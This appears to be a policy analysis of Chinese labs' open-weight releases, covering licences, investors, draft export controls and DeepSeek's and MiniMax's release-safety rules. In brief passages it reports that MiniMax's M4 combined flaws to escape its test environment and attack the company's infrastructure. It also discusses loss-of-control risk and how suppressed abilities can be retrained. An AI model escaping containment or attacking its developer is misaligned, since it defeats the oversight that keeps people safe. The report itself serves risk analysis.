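MiniMax went further than Moonshot and then partly retreated. Its licence for M2.7 (MiniMax, 2026) allowed non-commercial use on MIT-style terms but required prior written authorisation for any commercial use. Developers complained. When M3 came out, a MiniMax employee acknowledged that requiring approval for all commercial use had been too much, in a post collected by PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model*. The complaints were effective because developers had other open models to choose from.

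These releases show a gradual move towards charging for the strongest models, with some reversals, but four of the six companies still publish their best models.

### What investors will expect

Going public adds pressure to earn revenue. 孔 reports that Z.ai and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong and begun the process of listing in mainland China. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. DeepSeek has been preparing since August to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, and hopes to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027. Listed companies have to publish their accounts, and their shareholders will ask why other firms are earning money from models that their own company paid to train.

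DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. Its first round closed in June and raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from founder Liang Wenfeng. The second had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) by the end of October. At the same exchange rate, the two rounds total about $23 billion, 23 times the company's annualised revenue at the end of September. Not all of the money will go on training, but revenue at that level could not have paid for an expansion of this size.

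With so much cash, DeepSeek can afford to give its models away for longer, but it also has more investors to answer to. Few of them are ordinary financial investors, so it is harder to predict how they will want to use their influence. Tencent put 10 billion yuan into each round. The second round also included the phone maker vivo, the car maker Geely, the appliance maker Midea and the chip makers SMIC and CXMT. A company that builds DeepSeek's models into phones or cars gains from a good free model even if DeepSeek earns little from it. But it would gain more from privileged access to a closed model, so it might prefer that.

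State investors supplied 2 percent of the first round and about 27 percent of the second, or about 19 percent of the money across both. They include China Mobile and China Telecom, which run their own cloud businesses. These investments give Beijing another way to exert influence, though it had ways to stop a release before it owned any shares.

Liang has kept control of the company. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. DeepSeek left the valuation for the second round at about 500 billion yuan before the new money, even though investors offered far more than it had first sought, which founders who are short of cash rarely do. DeepSeek can probably ignore calls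 for quick revenue more easily than Moonshot can, for as long as Liang wants to.

Z.ai and MiniMax, which went public in January 2026, give some early evidence of how a listing affects openness. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 months later, so a listing doesn't force a company to close its models. After its own listing, MiniMax banned unapproved commercial use, but it also released M3 under a looser licence. Less than a year is a short time to judge shareholders' effect, especially while investors are still willing to fund losses.

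### Meta closes, then half reopens

Meta changed its policy without a government order, so its case helps separate commercial motives from political ones. It had long published its Llama models, but in July 2025 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that new safety concerns meant the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model.

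Meta gave safety as the reason for its caution, but much else had changed. Llama 4 had gone badly, and *Life After Llama* recounts critics' allegations that its training data contained benchmark answers. Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to run Meta's AI work, and offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It was also preparing to sell access to businesses, competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta's shares rose 6 percent on the day of the launch, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). That rise could reflect relief that Meta had a competitive model again as much as approval of its closed weights.

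Meta closed its models after its open flagship had disappointed people and while its spending was rising steeply, not because openness had succeeded. A Chinese lab could do the same after one or two weak releases, since an open model that few people want brings little of the attention that is supposed to justify giving it away.

The closure was also only partial. Zuckerberg had promised at the launch that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August he published a manifesto in favour of openness. On 12 October, Meta introduced its new flagships, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as closed models. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of an older, weaker model's weights under a licence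 with "limited commercial terms". Wang said Meta would not open its strongest models but would continue to release good open ones, according to IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026).

Meta's Muse Spark Open is a large model, with 816 billion weights. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by a wide margin at the time. Lambert wrote that without it and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have ranked above the best Western one. Meta had a reason to compete for the users of those Chinese models, and it had less to lose by publishing the older model because it was selling Wonder.

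The comparison between Meta and Chinese companies has limits. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can pay for AI research whether or not anyone buys access to its models. Moonshot has no such income, but Alibaba does, from shopping and cloud services. Like Meta, Alibaba keeps its flagship closed and releases open models below it, though its version of this arrangement is less generous than Meta's, at least for Qwen4.

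### A phase or a lasting strategy

Some observers think Chinese companies give their models away because they are latecomers that need to become known, and expect them to begin charging once they have customers who would pay. Alibaba's closed flagship models and Moonshot's contracts with hosts fit this view well. The other motives for openness also weaken once a company is famous, has raised money and has bought enough chips.

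Others expect companies that remain behind to keep publishing their weights. Customers who can rent the best model have little reason to rent a slightly worse one that is also closed, but open weights offer privacy, control and protection from a cut-off that a closed American model can't match. DeepSeek said in December that it would keep its weights open, subject to internal approval for stronger models (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Because DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares, it has a strong reason to reassure users, so whether it publishes the weights of its next flagship model will be better evidence than the statement.

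The releases of autumn 2026 suggest that closeness to the frontier does not decide which Chinese labs close their models first. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its servers in October, and Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each. Moonshot had never had a better opportunity to keep a model to itself, but it published the weights 12 days after the launch. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max that same month, although in Alibaba's own charts the model scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. On a different coding test, however, Qwen4-Max scored just above Opus 5.5.

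Whether a company owns a large cloud business is a better guide to whether it publishes its weights. Alibaba and ByteDance own one and have mostly kept their main models closed. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax don't own one, and they publish their weights. Six companies are too few to prove a rule, and Alibaba's plan to open Qwen3.8-Max doesn't fit the pattern. Still, if DeepSeek spends its new money on enough chips to serve most of its own users, its position will become more like Alibaba's, and Liang's preferences may be the only thing keeping its flagships open.

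Commercial pressure alone is unlikely to make every Chinese lab stop publishing weights at once. When one company closes its models, those that still publish can pick up its users, as the Chinese labs did when Llama faltered. A country that depends on open weights can switch labs as long as one still publishes. It is more likely to face longer delays before weights are published, fees for companies that host the models, and flagship models that it can rent but not download. The labs would all stop in the same year only if something affected them all, most likely action by the Chinese government.

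## How the Chinese state could restrict releases

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI and said that AI must be secure and always under human control. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he urged countries to encourage open source and sharing because these help innovation, industry and the practical use of AI. The speech also covered respect for different cultures, the role of the United Nations and help for poorer countries.

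Xi's keynote was his first at the World AI Conference and came a day after China launched its own international AI organisation. *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the speech as a pitch to the developing world and a dig at American export controls. Two weeks later, China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) praised open-weight models for keeping AI out of the sole control of large companies. Even so, a government could sincerely encourage open source while allowing only last year's models to leave the country.

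Officials were already discussing restrictions when Xi spoke. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that they had met AI companies to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. They were also considering limiting funding for AI start-ups and treating theft or leaks of model technology as an offence under the National Security Law. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. The breadth of these options is consistent with Webster's judgement in August that Beijing had not yet settled the balance. The October proposal is near the mild end of that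 range.

### The catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export in Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI (models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment.

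The catalogue is separate from the export controls that China has used to put pressure on foreign buyers of critical minerals, according to an explainer by the consultancy Trivium China, reposted on Personal Learnings. The catalogue dates from 2001 and covers civilian know-how that matters to China's industrial competitiveness, such as making advanced battery cathodes. The mineral restrictions come from the 2020 Export Control Law, which covers goods and technology with military uses, and Beijing has used that law to retaliate against the United States.

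Prohibited technologies cannot be exported from China, and restricted ones need a licence. Under the ordinary procedure, the ministry first has 30 working days to decide whether the exporter may negotiate with a foreign party. Once the exporter has a signed contract, the ministry has another 15 working days to issue the licence. This procedure suits a company selling a process to a foreign factory, but it doesn't fit a lab that posts weights on Hugging Face, because the lab has no buyer to negotiate or sign a contract with.

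The commerce ministry's spokesperson said on the day of the announcement that 14 of the 40 technologies would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted one. Two of the AI entries concern hacking. Technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI would be prohibited, and technology for finding software flaws with AI would be restricted. A general-purpose model can do some of both. Kimi K3 turned some known browser flaws into working attacks in the British and American tests, though nobody built it for that. If officials decided that a strong general model contained the prohibited technology, they could stop its release without changing any threshold, but nothing suggests that they read the entry that broadly now.

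### Compute, size and rank

According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a large model would need a licence if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight a model uses and each token it reads. About two of them go into making a prediction, and four into working out how to adjust the weights afterwards. For a model that uses 50 billion weights at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

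6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is 12 percent of the threshold. The lab would have to train the same model on about 333 trillion tokens to reach it. This calculation leaves out the later stage of training, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its results. That stage can add a lot to the total, but a model of this kind starts far below the threshold.

The size test gives a different result because it counts all the weights, not just those in use. If the model has 2.5 trillion weights, it needs a licence despite its modest training compute; if it has 1.5 trillion, the result depends on its ranking. Chinese labs favour models that use a small part of their weights at a time, so size and rank will usually determine whether their models need a licence.

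| Model | Total weights | Test it meets | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not compared here | Rank (second on one index at launch) | Yes |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Size | No |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Rank, by 荣's account | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | Probably none | Yes |
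| Qwen4-35B | 35 billion | Almost certainly none | Yes |

The ranking test is the vaguest and probably the most important. Rankings vary by benchmark: Kimi K3 came first in front-end coding but did poorly in mathematics. The result also depends on whether the ministry counts models or companies, since three versions of Claude could take three of the ten places. Any fixed number of weights will eventually become ordinary, but a top-ten test will always cover the leading models, including the Chinese ones that a country relying on open weights most wants.

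A model of any size can fall under export controls because of its training data. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that the draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Both are legal categories for information that bears on national security, and core data is the more sensitive. Few labs publish their training data, so outsiders could hardly check a decision based on it. The data test also leaves officials more room for judgement than the numerical tests do.

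### Renting, installing and publishing

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. When a customer in Brazil sends questions to a model in Hangzhou, only the answers leave the country, but if the developer installs the model on the customer's own machines, the weights leave too. The common cases are classified below, based on the spokesperson's answers.

| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
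|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No export licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Leaves already published weights online | Outside the catalogue |

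Companies must still apply for an automatic licence, but the ministry says that in practice they will be able to export as soon as they file.

The American order of June 2026 stopped hosted use, which Beijing would not restrict. The Biden administration's January 2025 framework, which the Trump administration withdrew that May, was closer to the Chinese draft. It set the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations for exports of model weights, but exempted published weights.

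Under the draft Chinese rules, a lab that gives its weights to the whole world would face less scrutiny than one that sells a single copy to a German bank. This makes sense if Beijing wants the influence that comes from open releases and distrusts private deals it cannot see, but not if its only worry is foreigners getting hold of the technology. The draft also makes selling private copies a less attractive alternative to open release, because a lab would need an ordinary licence for each restricted export. The simplest way to sell a closed flagship model abroad would be to host it, as Alibaba already does.

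### The first release

Announcement No. 48 excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), this exclusion covers past open releases, while future ones can get an automatic licence. Kimi K3 is over the size limit but already public, so 荣 expects the rules to have no real effect on it. The same goes for DeepSeek V4-Pro. ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt because Baidu has kept it closed.

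The exemption doesn't cover a model before its first release, because the weights are not yet public. A restricted model would therefore need clearance once, for its release, and the catalogue would no longer apply to it afterwards. A successor counts as new technology and would need its own clearance. Licences like Kimi K3's complicate this a little, because Moonshot requires a contract from large hosts, and when the host is American, that contract looks very like licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. The ministry has not explained whether a release on such terms counts as fully open.

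The word "automatic" therefore matters, because if Beijing moved open releases to the ordinary procedure, it could slow every flagship without refusing any. The two review periods add up to 45 working days, or nine weeks. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after its hosted launch, when they were 64 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. If Moonshot had applied on launch day and waited the full nine weeks, the weights would have come out 51 days later than they did, and 115 days behind the frontier. A lab could shorten the wait by applying before the launch, but it would then have to show officials an unfinished model.

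### Registration since October

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any technology on the proposed list, including exports they had begun but not finished. Registration covers selling the technology to a foreign party, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that puts its owner under foreign control. The Ministry of Commerce can add other cases by notice. Companies must state the recipient, country, purpose and expected price on the form. A company would find it hard to give these details for a free download, but registering would still give the ministry advance notice of the release.

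Registration could last for some time. For battery technology, the ministries opened a consultation in January 2025 and issued the final version that July. If the AI catalogue took about as long, the final version would be issued in about April 2027.

The first reported registrations came within a week. On 22 October, 玉渊谭天 wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed theirs. English-language reports treated this as an approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The original Chinese says only that the companies went through the registration procedure and completed their open-source release and overseas licensing, without mentioning a grant of rights. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. 界面新闻's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用*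 (2026) repeated the news without naming the models.

The episode shows that two leading labs could file their paperwork and release their work within six days of a new rule, at a time when the government wanted to calm foreign customers. Registration did not open a new market to either company. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek.

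Kimi K3.1 Pro offers better evidence of whether registration delays releases. Moonshot launched the hosted version about a week after Announcement No. 48. The model almost certainly met the ranking test, so Moonshot presumably had to register. Users waited only one day longer for the weights than they had for Kimi K3's in July, before any registration duty existed. The new rule therefore added at most a day to the wait in this case, though one release can't establish a pattern.

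### TikTok and Manus

Beijing has used the catalogue in a dispute with Washington before. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. On 28 August, while bidders were already negotiating, China's commerce and science ministries published a revised catalogue. The new restricted items included technology for recommending personalised content based on data analysis, which describes the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos. The text did not mention ByteDance or TikTok. ByteDance said it would comply, and any sale that included the algorithm then needed permission from Beijing as well as Washington.

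Beijing kept that veto for more than five years. In March 2023, when American politicians again demanded a sale, China's commerce ministry said it would oppose one and that exporting the technology required a licence. Beijing consented to the deal that closed in January 2026, under which ByteDance licensed the algorithm instead of selling it.

The TikTok case shows that officials can quickly change the general catalogue to target a particular transaction, and that they may prefer holding a veto to using it. It is a weaker guide to open weights. ByteDance had never published its algorithm and could transfer it only through a deal that Beijing could block. Once a model's weights are published, they are available abroad, so a similar change to the catalogue would have to come before the release, perhaps in the days between the model's hosted launch and the promised date for its weights.

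The more recent case of Manus probably did more to shape the October draft. Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. 荣 recounts that several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. China blocked the purchase on 27 April 2026, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), and ordered the parties to undo it. By August, Manus was independent again. Beijing did this through its foreign investment review, without any AI entry in the catalogue. Under the new registration duty for companies that pass into foreign control, the ministry would learn of such a deal earlier.

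The Manus case also shows that the state has power over labs beyond the catalogue. Officials could probably stop DeepSeek's next release with a phone call. Formal rules give them advance notice of releases and a legal basis for punishing a company that ignores the call.

### What Beijing gets from openness

Chinese leaders have reasons to let releases continue beyond the labs' commercial ones. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a theory in which the country whose models everyone adopts and improves leads in AI, even if another country has the best model. The commission leaves open whether China chose this approach or adapted to a shortage of computing power.

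How long the policy lasts depends partly on why Beijing supports openness. If openness makes up for a lack of chips, Beijing might value it less once Chinese companies have enough to serve the world from their own data centres. If Beijing wants foreign developers to build on Chinese models regardless of the chip shortage, more chips wouldn't reduce its support. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found Chinese companies adapting to the shortage in ways that looked increasingly durable, which is some reason to expect openness to continue after the shortage ends.

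Openness also helps Chinese diplomacy. Xi said in July that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country" (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). That message is more persuasive when a ministry in Nairobi can download Chinese weights, particularly after Washington's June cut-off. China would lose this advantage if it banned releases.

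But the October proposal also favours members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China launched in July. The commerce ministry promises extra help with technology exports between them. A post by 玉渊谭天 mentions this promise and also criticises the United States for sorting countries into friends and others. While weights are free for everyone, membership doesn't affect access to them. If Beijing stopped worldwide releases, though, it could still license its best models to members, leaving countries outside the organisation worse off than those inside.

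The first argument for restricting releases is that open models can be misused. The ministry's spokesperson said that non-state groups might use AI that writes malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence systems and government networks. RANE reported in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, though this may overstate its ability, given the lag that AISI measured that month. Even so, attackers can use an open Chinese model against Chinese targets as easily as against American ones. Kendra Schaefer, who discussed the July talks on the Trivium China Podcast, lists security risk and the competitiveness of Chinese models among the priorities that Beijing is trying to balance.

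### Housekeeping, a reserve power or a closing door

The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. It has amended the catalogue several times since 2001, and Announcement No. 48 covers solar panels and gene therapy as well as AI. 玉渊谭天 adds that drafting began in the first half of 2026, that officials consulted leading companies, and that some technical entries changed as the industry developed. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cites Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who noted that an export control is usually not a ban.

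That account is accurate but incomplete, because routine revisions don't usually impose duties from the day the consultation opens. The timing is also hard to interpret, because the start of drafting is dated only to "the first half of 2026". If drafting began in January, Beijing was acting before the American cut-off of 12 June, but if it began in late June, Beijing may have been reacting to the cut-off.

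Others see the start of a retreat from openness. 荣 writes that Chinese AI policy has entered a stage in which technological sovereignty comes first, and in July the Trivium podcast described Beijing as moving to restrict how far its open models could spread. The strongest argument for this view is that the draft would create a legal category for the best models and a compulsory step before their release. However, the draft also exempts everything already published and promises near-instant licences for the rest, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was allowed out during the consultation. Officials would not have done these things if they wanted to end open releases.

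The draft makes most sense as a power held in reserve. It puts little burden on the labs today, shows the government what is about to leave the country, and would let it tighten control later by ending automatic licensing instead of passing a law. This suggests that the government does not fully trust the labs but has not decided to stop them. Gradient Flow similarly concluded in July that Chinese open models were not about to disappear, but that users should no longer take future releases for granted.

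### What might move Beijing

A serious attack on Chinese infrastructure using a Chinese open model would be the most likely trigger for restrictions. It would match the danger the ministry has already described, and officials would find it hard to defend the next release. They might limit the restrictions to cyber ability, for example by requiring tests before granting a licence. Some labs have begun to set their own safety conditions, which would make that easier.

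Beijing could also restrict releases if a Chinese lab took a clear lead. As long as American models are ahead, publishing a Chinese model's weights gives American labs little they lack. If a Chinese lab found a method that put it well ahead, publishing the weights would help its rivals catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached second place without a visible reaction from Beijing, so being close to the frontier is evidently not enough to prompt restrictions. Nobody knows how Beijing would treat a model six months ahead of its American rivals.

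American pressure could lead Beijing either to restrict model releases or to promote them. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist cited by China Money Network, saw the October draft as a sign that the trade truce was fragile and warned that Washington might soon respond with its own restrictions. Five days after the announcement, the commerce ministry publicly objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Beijing could retaliate by holding back new models, or offer to limit releases as part of its talks with Washington. But the countries that would lose most from a halt are the ones China is courting, while American companies have other models to use. Sanctions that shut Chinese labs out of the American market might instead give Beijing more reason to promote open weights elsewhere.

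The final catalogue will give the clearest early sign of whether the state will restrict releases. If open-source releases keep their automatic licence, the government will have confirmed its current policy in law. If the licence disappears, or applies only to models outside the top ten, the next flagship will need permission that officials can refuse. An informal instruction would be much harder to detect, because the lab could say that its weights were not ready.

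## Safety conditions that Chinese labs now set on publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release as open weights. The company says it will keep publishing weights because doing so speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect its models and lets users keep their data at home. But if a model matches or beats the best open model at something dangerous, a company committee must now approve its release. The same evening, MiniMax launched its strongest model and said the weights would come later. Neither company cited an order from Beijing.

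### How DeepSeek assesses a model

DeepSeek looks at four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because it copies or improves itself.

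In each area, according to 智东西, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. The distinction is less reassuring once the weights are public, because a user can train the inclination into the model.

DeepSeek approves hosted service and the publication of weights separately, because a download doesn't include the filters on its servers. Before it publishes any weights, it must test the model in all four areas without those filters, so a model could be approved for hosted service but not for publication.

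DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers in each area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with the frontier models that other companies offer only through controlled services. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 in one area and the frontier models score 80. Three candidate models would fall into different tiers.

| Candidate's score | Tier | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
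|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1, below the best open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| 70 | L2, at or above the best open model but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
| 82 | L3, at or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

In a red-line analysis, staff estimate how close the remaining risk comes to an outcome DeepSeek will not accept. They must record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and how much the release would add to the danger, by itself and cumulatively. ChinaTechNews reports that the red lines refer to categories in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release, such as changes to the model itself. 凤凰网科技 reports that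 if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities.

The table's scores are a simplification, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that a model's place in a general ranking doesn't decide its tier. A model that is mediocre overall could still be L3 in biology alone. Since the weights come as one package, DeepSeek would have to meet the L3 conditions before publishing any of them.

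The tiers measure a model against its rivals, so the same model can change tier without becoming any safer. If another company's closed model reached 90, the candidate at 82 would drop from L3 to L2 and no longer need a documented margin. Only the red-line analysis assesses how much harm a model could do in absolute terms, and DeepSeek doesn't require it at L1.

### If every lab used the same rule

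A country that relies on open weights cares most about the releases that narrow the gap with the best closed models. Under DeepSeek's rule, a model that beats the best open model in a risk area is at least L2 in that area. Kimi K3 would have been L2 for hacking in July, since it beat the best open model but fell well short of the American ones.

If every lab that publishes weights adopted the rule, and every committee refused L2 and L3 releases, open models as a group would stop improving in the areas the rule covers. This would happen even though the rule looks reasonable for each lab. Labs could still publish models that scored 55 or 59, but the best open model would stay at 60. If the frontier rose from 80 to 94, the gap would grow from 20 points to 34.

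A single lab could end the freeze. If Moonshot or Amazon published a model that scored 75, the open reference would rise to 75 for everyone, and DeepSeek could publish its 70-point model as L1 without asking the committee. The reference would never fall, because nobody can recall published weights. The least cautious capable lab would therefore set the level at which all the others could publish freely. A freeze would last only if almost every capable lab held back, including the American ones.

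The rule also makes publication easiest for a lab that trails. This is partly sensible, because a model that is worse than one people can already download should add little danger unless it is much cheaper to run. In the British tests in July, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost far less to run than the stronger GLM-5.2. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the weaker model, so an L1 release can still add to the risk.

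DeepSeek adopted the rule when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of it on general indexes. If the same order holds in the four risk areas, most of DeepSeek's next models could be L1, and the policy would have little effect on the company until it had a model good enough to lead other open models.

A freeze might affect only dangerous abilities, because the tiers cover four areas rather than general skill. A lab could still publish a better translator, for example. Hacking is harder to separate from useful work, because a model that is good at finding and fixing faults in code is likely to be good at exploiting them. A lab that wanted to publish a strong coding model as L1 would probably have to weaken it first, and MiniMax has tried something similar with its latest model.

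### MiniMax M4

M4 has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them at a time. MiniMax says it matches the best Chinese and open models on most of the tasks the company observed, including coding, chip design and finance.

MiniMax also found abilities in M4 that it did not want to give everyone. The company says M4 broke peer-reviewed encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks, and found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code in everyday use (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). In other tests, M4 combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's infrastructure, which the company then strengthened.

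MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a few "compliant domestic research institutions". A Chinese university might therefore get the stronger version, while a university in Kenya or Germany would have to use the weaker one. Unlike DeepSeek's restriction, MiniMax's applies to hosted users as well as to people who download the weights.

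Reports differ on which model broke the encryption. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post article, attributes the breaks to an M4 model. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributes them to MIM, a separate internal model that only vetted researchers can use. Both accounts could be roughly right if MIM is an earlier or more specialised relative of M4, as it might be. If the code-breaking ability belongs to MIM, MiniMax could publish M4's weights without releasing that ability.

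AIAIAI.FYI reports that researchers had submitted the broken algorithms to NIST, the American standards agency. A submission is only a candidate, and NIST rejects many, so breaking one doesn't expose the encryption that banks use. But it does suggest that the model could find weaknesses that the designers and their reviewers had missed.

MiniMax has not given a firm date for publishing M4's weights, whereas Moonshot announced a date for Kimi K3.1 Pro and kept to it. On launch day, 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reported that the weights would follow in a few weeks. Three days later, a machine-written brief, DoNews' *MiniMax发布M4大模型* (2026), said that MiniMax would publish them once the model had passed internal and third-party safety evaluations. Both could describe the same plan, but a condition is a weaker commitment than a date because the company can't say in advance when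 or whether the model will pass.

If MiniMax does publish the weakened version, the restrictions may not last, because users can sometimes restore suppressed abilities through further training. The third-party evaluators would need to test the model as they receive it and also estimate how much it would cost someone to restore those abilities.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Ma also writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have "reportedly disclosed new safety restrictions" to curb misuse of their models, but names no document, model or threshold. Such restrictions could be as minor as new terms of use or extra filters on a hosted service, neither of which would stop a lab from publishing weights.

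In early December, there was too little evidence to conclude that Chinese labs as a group had made publication conditional on safety, although the Global Times, the state-run paper that carried Ma's article, presents this as an industry trend. Only DeepSeek had a detailed public rule, and only MiniMax had decided to delay publication. Recent releases by other companies don't settle the matter. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed fits its cloud business as well as it fits a safety policy, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro a month before DeepSeek's policy came out.

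### Concern, regulators or revenue

The labs have some reasons of their own for concern, such as a model attacking its developer's infrastructure. DeepSeek's interest in safety also predates the policy. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) relays a report that the company had quietly assessed the risks its models pose to public safety. In a 2025 Nature paper, DeepSeek wrote that its R1 model was "relatively unsafe" without its external risk controls, according to tech360.tv. The new tests without server-side filters address that weakness. DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI's independent evaluation of V4-Pro, which came out on 25 November and included unflattering results.

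MiniMax's behaviour in November is harder to interpret. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that the company published attacks that an internal model had helped to find. The attacks were on experimental schemes, so publishing them warned the designers and put few users at risk, though a lab that feared misuse above all might have kept the code private. Releasing a model that can find new attacks is riskier. The papers were also good advertising for MiniMax, which was about to launch a flagship model.

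The labs may also be trying to stay ahead of regulators. In September 2025, China's most influential AI standards body released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which responds to the spread of open-source models, covers the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons, and sets out a way to grade risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). DeepSeek's policy deals with all three. DeepSeek also published an earlier document, on how it filters training data, while Beijing was increasing its oversight (Chow, *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*). Since October, labs have had to register certain models with the commerce ministry before exporting them, and M4 is large enough to require registration. A lab that already has a committee and test results on file will find it easier to answer officials' questions. DeepSeek also wants permission to list its shares in Shanghai.

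DeepSeek may have European officials in mind too. "Systemic risk" is the European Union AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act's accompanying guidance lists nearly the same four areas. If DeepSeek only wanted to please Beijing, it would probably have written more about political content, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as an unwavering focus of the Communist Party.

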